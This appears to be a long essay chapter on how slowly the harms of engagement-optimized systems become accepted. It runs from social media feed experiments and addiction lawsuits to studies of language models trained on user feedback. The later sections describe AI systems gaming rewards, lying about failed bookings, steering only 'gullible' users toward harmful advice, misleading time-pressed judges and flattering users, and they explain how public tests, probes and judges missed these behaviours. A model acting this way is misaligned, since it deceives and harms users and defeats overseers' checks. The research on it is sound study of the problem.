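Academics got their first large experiment on Facebook and Instagram by working with Meta, which owns both. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. The study ran for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) list three related experiments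 on Meta's platforms that removed reshares, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None changed political attitudes either.

Many people thought these results cleared Meta. But in 2024 researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued that Meta had temporarily changed its standard ranking around the election to show fewer untrustworthy sources. If so, the control group was on Meta's emergency settings, and the experiment could not show how a chronological feed compares with the ordinary algorithm in an ordinary month. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experiments' validity is still debated.

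The criticism is a good one, but the emergency settings may not have produced the null result on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in attitudes when they took X's algorithm away from people who had been using it (76% of their participants).

The reason may be the accounts that people had started following under the algorithm, and the X experiment gives an idea of how much these matter. After seven weeks, a chronological feed would have shown people who had been given the algorithm 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed chronological. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else, for instance in how much control they want. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that this partly explains why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off had none.

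By 2020 Meta could not easily have tested the effect of switching its feed algorithm on, because few American adults who used Facebook would have been new to the algorithm. The best time to randomize people into the algorithmic feed was when Facebook introduced it, but outsiders had no way to do so then.

### Taking out the hostile posts

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it changes everything at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that targeted only hostile posts, without the company's permission. A browser extension intercepted a person's feed on X and sent it to a server, where a large language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence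 and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension then reordered the posts before the person saw them.

The experiment took place in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, some people saw 91% fewer posts flagged as hostile than a control group did, while others saw 23% more than a separate control group. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

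Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-run growth in American partisan animosity. That comparison may overstate the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true figure could be close to zero, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The change in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause.

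Across all the groups, 74% of participants thought the extension had made no difference to their experience, and the rest guessed at changes the team had not made. The team also found no significant difference in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. Most users apparently couldn't tell whether somebody had removed nearly all the hostile politics from their feed, and a company watching its usual figures in a test of this size would not have noticed the change either.

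Stray and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American adults used an extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The control group kept the platforms' ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives that the researchers had chosen, three of them through a competition:

- promoting posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning;
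- doing the same while also demoting insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets.

The researchers had planned to pool the five, which together reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The five had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or attitudes to political violence.

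Three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly: hostility, time spent, and users' reports of their experiences. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive but only about a 1% chance of three. So the rankings probably had some effect, though the evidence that they reduced hostility in particular is weaker.

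Users who saw the less divisive ranking reported slightly worse experiences than the control group. They also spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If Facebook had run this trial and judged it by time spent and satisfaction, it would have kept the more divisive ranking.

Small effects also help explain why the proof took so long. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about $15.7/\delta^2$ people in each. For a difference of 0.03, that is roughly 17,000 per group if they survey each person once. Surveying the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, brings the number down, but academics still need thousands of volunteers and several months. They also need software that can judge a post's content in seconds, which Piccardi and colleagues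 say recent progress in language models made possible.

### Why the experiments disagree

Thermometer ratings and similar questions measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party as opposed to disagreement about policy. The experiments had different results for it. The participant counts below include the control groups.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length of the change | Affective polarization |
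|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No detectable change, though policy opinions moved |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 727 | 7 days | Lower |
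| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 529 | 7 days | Higher |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Slightly lower |

Piccardi and colleagues found a change in a week and Guess and colleagues found none in three months, so duration does not explain the disagreement. The choice of outcome explains some of it. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than party identity, which might take much longer than a few weeks. That fits the X experiment, where views on policy changed and loyalties didn't. But the choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation, because dislike of the other party is supposed to change slowly, and Piccardi and colleagues changed it in a week.

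The most important difference is probably what each experiment changed in the feed. Switching between X's two feeds changes several things at once. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainers, and some of these differences may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents and left the rest of the feed alone. On this reading, the results are compatible because hostile posts do have an effect, but replacing the algorithm with the newest posts from the same accounts does not reliably remove them.

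Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry political tweets, but when Piccardi and colleagues looked only at political posts, the ones they had flagged got no more engagement than moderate ones. Perhaps anger draws engagement and antidemocratic attitudes don't, or X's algorithm changed between early 2023 and mid-2024.

None of these experiments measures the spillover, because each changes the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with millions. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small artificial platform to study part of it. Participants arrive one after another, see a ranked list of news articles and click on one. They may also "highlight" it, much as people like or share a post. Each plain click adds 1 to an article's popularity and each highlighted click adds $1+\eta$, where the platform sets $\eta$. At the highest setting, $\eta=100$, one highlighted click counts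 as much as 101 plain clicks. A second setting controls how separate the rankings are for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers.

People with extreme views highlight more often, so a high $\eta$ gives them more influence over what the next reader sees. In an experiment with hundreds of participants, a platform with strong rewards for highlighting and strong personalization led people to read more extreme and more polarized news than one with neither. D'Ignazi and colleagues compare this combination with Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". They measured what people read, not what they came to believe. The loop they found depends on other users' highlights, so an experiment that changes one person's feed at a time would mostly miss it.

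### A verdict about a different harm

The public formed its view before these experiments. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify negative and hostile content and should not. Institutions that can penalize companies acted later, and mainly over a different complaint.

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, had settled before the trial.

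The case was about a young person's compulsive use, not outrage, political polarization or the weight given to angry-face reactions. Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. The closest parallel to compulsive use in the research on feeds is the overrun in the two-selves model.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to throw out the verdict. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, with detailed arguments to follow. No ruling on either appeal has been reported, so the verdict stands for now.

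Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Two teenagers' claims against Meta and Snap were due to reach a jury in the autumn, in what Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described as the second trial involving individual plaintiffs. Meta settled with both by the end of October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Snap settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. So only one jury has decided a case of this kind.

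Governments have got further. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion and 48 states.) Under the settlement, children will get a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). None of these terms concerns how Facebook ranks political posts. In New Mexico, which sued separately, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March, and in August the judge added $567 million and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

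The states began investigating after newspapers reported on the leaked Facebook documents in 2021. They sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, so a binding change in the product came about five years after the evidence was published. A settlement is not a finding of fact, since a company may pay to avoid the risk and embarrassment of a trial.

Some of the verdict's sharpest critics have no sympathy for Meta. Mike Masnick, who calls it "a terrible company", argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that the legal theory behind the verdict threatens every website that hosts other people's posts. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from being sued over what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the platforms' design instead. Masnick replies that design can't be separated from content, since nobody would become addicted to an Instagram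 with the same endless scroll and autoplay if every video showed paint drying. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom he quotes, considers the line between design and publishing decisions illusory. Every forum and search engine has to put posts in some order, and a small site can't afford to defend its choice in court.

The thought experiment shows that harm requires content people want to watch, but not that design adds nothing. In the two-selves model, if autoplay raised $p$, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, from 0.5 to 0.75 for gripping videos, the overrun would grow from one item to three. With paint drying, $p$ would be zero however the page was designed. Masnick's argument is much stronger as a claim about law, because the best legal rule can protect a publisher even when its product contributes to a real harm.

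Meta also maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app, and YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform. Meta's objection is the more serious one as a matter of evidence, because nobody can know how one woman's childhood would have gone without Instagram. The jury had to judge what was likely from testimony about her life, and its verdict shows little about how many other people the same features have harmed.

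The feed experiments don't support or undermine a claim about a child who couldn't stop scrolling. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that changing the ranking affected well-being, but both studied adults who kept using the platforms, and the average participant on X was about 50 years old. The courts have gone furthest on a harm that these experiments didn't test, and have reached no comparable verdict on the one they did.

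### Can anyone time the acceptance of a disputed harm?

A sceptic may object that acceptance has been slow only if the critics of feeds are correct. If feeds don't polarize people, then nobody has been slow to accept that they do, and the researchers who kept doubting it were right to.

This objection holds for the broadest claims. Nobody has shown that feeds made American politics much more hostile than it would otherwise have been, and the spillover may never be measurable because there is no longer an unaffected country to compare. So it would be wrong to say that recognition of this harm is ten years late. People can also accept a claim early because it is alarming, as they did with radicalization on YouTube.

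The objection is weaker against narrower claims, which can be dated. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016. About seven years later, in 2023, outsiders showed that the feed favoured political tweets people said they didn't want. In 2024, after about eight years, outsiders showed that hostile posts on the site make people feel colder towards the other party. Neither result depends on what feeds have done to the country as a whole, and both are far from generally accepted.

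Leaving out everything still in dispute would also bias the average lag downward. If three exploits appear in the same year and take 1, 3 and 15 years to be established, someone who counts only the settled cases after ten years gets an average of 2 years, when the true average is 6.3. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they record those patients as having survived "at least" that long. Similarly, a harm still disputed after ten years can be recorded as having a lag to acceptance of at least ten years, if it is real.

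We can also time the argument without taking a side, by measuring how long a question stays open after somebody raises it. Tufekci criticized YouTube's recommendations in 2018, and by 2022 studies of what real people watched had cast serious doubt on the strongest form of her complaint. Whether feeds polarize their users has stayed open for longer. Meta's experiments seemed to settle the question in 2023, but by 2026 new experiments and the dispute over Meta's control group had reopened it. This second case is more troubling for anyone who expects AI's faults to become obvious through use, because billions of people had used these feeds for years and their experience did not settle the matter.

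## What training experiments show about noticing exploits in language models

Researchers who study a social media feed from outside start with a finished system and users whose habits it has shaped for years. Experiments with language models can be better controlled, because the researchers choose the feedback, train a model on it and compare the result with an otherwise identical model. They know what the training changed, so they can check which people and tests would have found it.

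### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply and attach a heart to it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. They name recommender systems as their inspiration and cite the YouTube paper on predicting watch time. They object that the paid raters in ordinary RLHF follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what users want. They chose hearts over the thumbs-up button partly because hearts were more strongly associated with return visits. Among new users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

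Users put a heart on about one reply in 1,000. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to one in ten, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would put a heart on a reply, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. The team concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release.

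During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the software picked the one with the highest score and adjusted the chatbot to write more like it. Reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

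| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| "Visible reward hacking?" | No | No | Yes |

The last row gives Han and colleagues' own verdict. "Reward hacking" usually means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Feedback exploitation is the kind of reward hacking that works on people's reactions.

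The farewells arose because people often give hearts at the end of a chat. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so training favoured goodbyes, including premature ones. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with a cheerful farewell, and did so again each time the user typed more. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

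In Han and colleagues' results, the version that earned 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often. They nevertheless write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

### When a hack becomes visible

The moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions, but the researchers who trained it still marked it "No" for visible reward hacking because they saw no repetitive farewells. By "visible" they meant that someone reading the conversations would find one that was plainly absurd.

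A user had little chance of noticing the difference, since the word "bye" appeared in about one in 50 replies from the moderate version and one in 140 from the baseline. Staff reading samples would not have done much better. For the usual 80% chance of telling a rate of 2.0% from one of 0.72%, they would have needed about 1,300 replies from each version, and they would have had to know which word to count. A computer can quickly count a word in a million replies. The difficulty was thinking of the word, which became easy to spot because the aggressive version overused it. Training a deliberately over-optimized version and then searching the milder one for the same habits may be one of the easiest ways to find an exploit of this sort.

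It would not find everything. Suppose a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart wherever it appears. The aggressive version added goodbyes to about 2% of its replies, so they would have raised the number of hearts by about 2%. The other 26 points would have come from something else. Han and colleagues think it was mostly tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They concede that reading examples and running a sentiment classifier does not scale and misses finer changes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

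It is hard to say whether the cheerfulness was an exploit. People may like a cheerful chatbot, in which case the hearts were working as intended. But the heart model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) found that models tuned for warmth made more errors, especially when users stated a belief along with the question. A pair of replies in Meta's appendix shows how such a change can go unnoticed. A user says that the day is going badly, and both replies offer to talk about it. The baseline reply ends with a question about what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ends with reassurance and a list of resources. Both are kind, and few people would notice that the second lacks the closing question.

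Other developers have hit the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They also skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it for the final answer, which teaches a reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. In a small study, models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation had agreed well with the team's main reward model, but this agreement did not predict what happened in training. After an experiment that trained on user signals failed, the team stopped optimizing them directly and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

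Like clickbait, the goodbye hack was bad for the company. A chatbot that ends conversations early reduces the engagement Meta wants, and Han and colleagues list retention among the signals they would like to optimize later. A hack that kept people talking would have looked like an improvement, as overlong viewing did on YouTube.

### The case that real users make hacks easier to catch

The best evidence for optimism about noticing exploits comes from programming. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses and can release an improved version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues admit that this gives the model more to exploit. But they treat each hack as a bug report, and they argue that real users make hacks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done complain, whereas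 a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

Cursor describes two exploits that its model Composer learned in training. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model could avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing a broken command. Composer learned to do this, and Cursor responded by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Staff saw on a chart that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and changed the reward.

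Composer asked too many questions and Meta's chatbot too few, in each case because of a scoring detail that nobody had intended. Cursor could catch its problem because it knew roughly how often a coding assistant should edit code, and it could check whether the edits were still in the codebase later, which is hard to fake. There is no comparable figure for how often a chatbot should comfort people or disagree with them. Jackson and colleagues' argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which is disputed.

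Even a live test with real users can mislead, because users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model can improve its score by getting people to ask things it is good at. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 90% of people who ask easy questions and 40% of those who ask hard ones. If half the questions are hard, its approval rate is 65%. If a new version discourages hard questions until they make up only a fifth of the total, approval rises to 80% although no answer has improved. An analyst who looked only at approval would release the new version. Comparing the two versions on the same set of questions would show that the answers had not improved, but it would also miss improvements that users discover only by trying new things.

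### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

Meta's hack was at least visible to everyone who used the chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether training on user reactions could produce harm that only a few people would see. Their chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. For ethical and practical reasons, other language models rather than real people played the users and rated its replies.

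The experiment put simulated users in four situations. They confided a temptation such as returning to heroin, asked the chatbot to book something when the booking tool was broken, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. After each round, the software trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then started again. When harmful behaviour could win over all the users, it appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take "a small hit" before a big night at his restaurant. It told users that their reservations had gone through when the tool had returned an error, and they rewarded it because they could not see the error.

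Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the confiding situation exploitable. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history, which described some as independent and others as gullible. After training, it gave sound advice to the 98% and harmful advice to the 2%. In a demonstration, two users wrote the same message about shouting at their staff and their wives. The chatbot helped the "independent" user with his anger, but told the "gullible" one that his wife should be more submissive. The earlier invented example of a flattering chatbot assumed this behaviour, in which averages hide the harm to a small group.

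The team gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Confiding users, all exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Confiding users, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Confiding users, with safety data mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
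| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on harmful actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests had some value, since scores on the first rose for two of the models trained entirely on exploitable users. But the model that lied about bookings scored the same as before training, and the one that harmed only 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. Safety data undermined the tests most, because it improved all three scores while leaving the harmful advice mostly in place. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem solved.

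Williams and colleagues also tried having a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking situation, though, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. When asked about a weekend pass to a film festival, it suggested watching a few subtitled trailers first. Users will discover that a restaurant booking doesn't exist when they arrive, but they won't find out that they were gently talked out of making one. This result, from one of four situations tested in a laboratory, fits the prediction in the 2022 reply to the optimistic forecast that correcting visible faults would leave behind the ones people can't see.

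The judge caught overt harm in the confiding and political conversations but was less reliable on subtler manipulation. It also needed conversations like those used in training, which outsiders do not have. Reading the chatbot's reasoning was of limited help, because when the researchers gave it a private space to think before replying, it sometimes planned to manipulate the user but mostly wrote justifications for whatever the training had rewarded.

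These results depend on simulated users the researchers designed to be exploitable, and on a small model that had notes about who was gullible. In follow-up tests the chatbot could also identify such users from subtler cues, though less accurately in some cases. Judge models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o-mini, so a developer who reads flagged conversations today would probably catch more. The experiment shows that an exploit can stay confined to a few people and go undetected in public tests, but not how often commercial training produces one.

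### What a company found in its own conversations

Data from real users partly fit the worry. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without anyone reading the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, leave moral judgements to the chatbot or let it script important personal decisions. In some, Claude affirmed elaborate persecution stories, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

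Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. An employee who read 100 conversations at random would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing a case. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest. A reward model that Anthropic had explicitly trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

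Some users later said they regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence of harm, but the researchers could look only within single conversations, where most later regrets would not appear. They also cannot say whether the ratings caused the behaviour. The share of rated conversations at risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because of newer models, a change in who gives ratings or users' greater willingness to confide.

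Anthropic looked for harm that its users had approved of and published the result. That weakens the 2022 reply's assumption that companies do not look much beyond complaints. But to find the pattern, Anthropic had to classify more than a million private conversations, which no outsider could have done.

### Answers that persuade the checker

Developers who distrust users' ratings can pay people to check answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that this safeguard fails too. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten computing students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for judging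 correctly.

After RLHF, the judges approved of more of the models' work, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although it was hardly more often correct. They also accepted wrong work more readily:

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
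| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in no less effort, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that a person would write, while failing more thorough ones. In its answers about the stories, the model defended wrong choices with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes a quarter of an hour to read. The judges had three minutes, so they depended on the model's argument.

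Wen and colleagues warned that developers might not notice either, because spot checks work only if the person checking is not fooled. They also tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deceit in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had earlier detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance on their own model. A probe works only if deceit changes the model's internal activity, and a model that has merely drifted towards persuasive answers may not show such a change.

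The paper became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had been far from ordinary. The software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, so in roughly 87% of cases the model lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model that scored the arguments had not received the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The model could therefore learn to write persuasive arguments even when it had no way to find the right answer.

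They first became suspicious because each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen's team had started from already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which the team had not known. As with Meta's goodbyes, counting the answers would have revealed the fault.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. The hack disappeared, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72% during training as the reward rose. When they put the shortened stories back, accuracy stayed near chance but the hack did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information explained the hack entirely, because the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. They checked only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. On the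 programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. They say that shortening inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long document either. Their paper did not mention this and described the set-up as standard practice.

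The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF. One of them, Carroll, co-led the targeted-manipulation experiments, and the critique calls the general danger plausible. The original result still supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can learn to convince people who are short of time if the judge in training can't check the facts. That condition is likely to become more common as models take on work that is hard for anybody to check. The critique did not appear until 2026, well over a year after the paper it criticized, even though the paper's code was public. In the meantime, other researchers cited the result as a natural example.

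### Users who call flattery objective

Wen's judges wanted the right answer and were paid for it, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may want something else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 widely used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate was zero in one of the three comparisons. That comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases where the community had decided they were. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

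The Reddit verdicts provided an independent record of what other people think. Without such a record, nobody could have said that 51% was too high. The verdicts are imperfect because Reddit has its own norms, but the team got similar results using paid participants' judgements.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested whether users needed such a record. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the less agreeable one. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the sycophantic group apologized or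 admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say that they would return. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but neither that nor a plainer, less friendly style protected them from its influence. Exploitation felt like good advice in these experiments, whereas the forecast that people will notice misaligned chatbots through everyday use assumes that it feels slightly wrong.

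This evidence is limited because nobody in the study talked to both versions, and people who did might have noticed which one was flattering them. Participants also had only one conversation, which is little time to grow tired of praise. The replies either supported the user or disapproved, so people may have preferred the flattering version partly because they dislike being told off. Cheng and colleagues also tested finished models, so their figures show how much the models flatter but not whether training on human reactions taught them to.

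### From noticing flattery to blaming the training

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' comments about flattery from ChatGPT, which show that some people do notice the flattery. Some users had stopped chatting with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. One wrote that out of loneliness "you begin accepting it", which describes noticing the flattery without being able to act on it. Many explained the flattery as a business decision to keep them engaged, and others blamed users. Only about 0.05% of the discussion pointed to RLHF as the main cause.

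That is a problem for the 2022 forecast, which depends on people connecting the fault with how developers train the system. The business explanation may be partly right and could lead to pressure on companies, but it would not make anyone worry about a future model trained by a well-meaning developer with the same method.

Researchers also disagree about the connection. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy often grows during preference training because human judgements are biased towards agreement. It finds that a reward model's bias predicts which way the chatbot's behaviour will drift. If that holds up, a developer could test the reward model before training and find the fault before any user encountered it. Outsiders could do this only if companies released their reward models.

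*Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) followed sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose whole training process is public. It traces most of the behaviour to earlier stages, when the model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers selected by developers. On this view, blaming users' preferences understates developers' responsibility. The two findings are compatible if early training creates the habit and feedback strengthens it in some systems, and the public models may differ from commercial ones that learn from users' own reactions. But the source of the sycophancy affects what a test can detect. Meta's experiment compared versions with and without training on hearts, which can't reveal flattery already in the baseline.

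## ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025: one version caught in three days and another left in place for months

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had started flattering people absurdly. This was the fastest correction of feedback exploitation in this history. But users had already been complaining for a month about the version that OpenAI restored, which remained the default until August.

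OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In November the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem before the release.

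### How the April update got through testing

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them in one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

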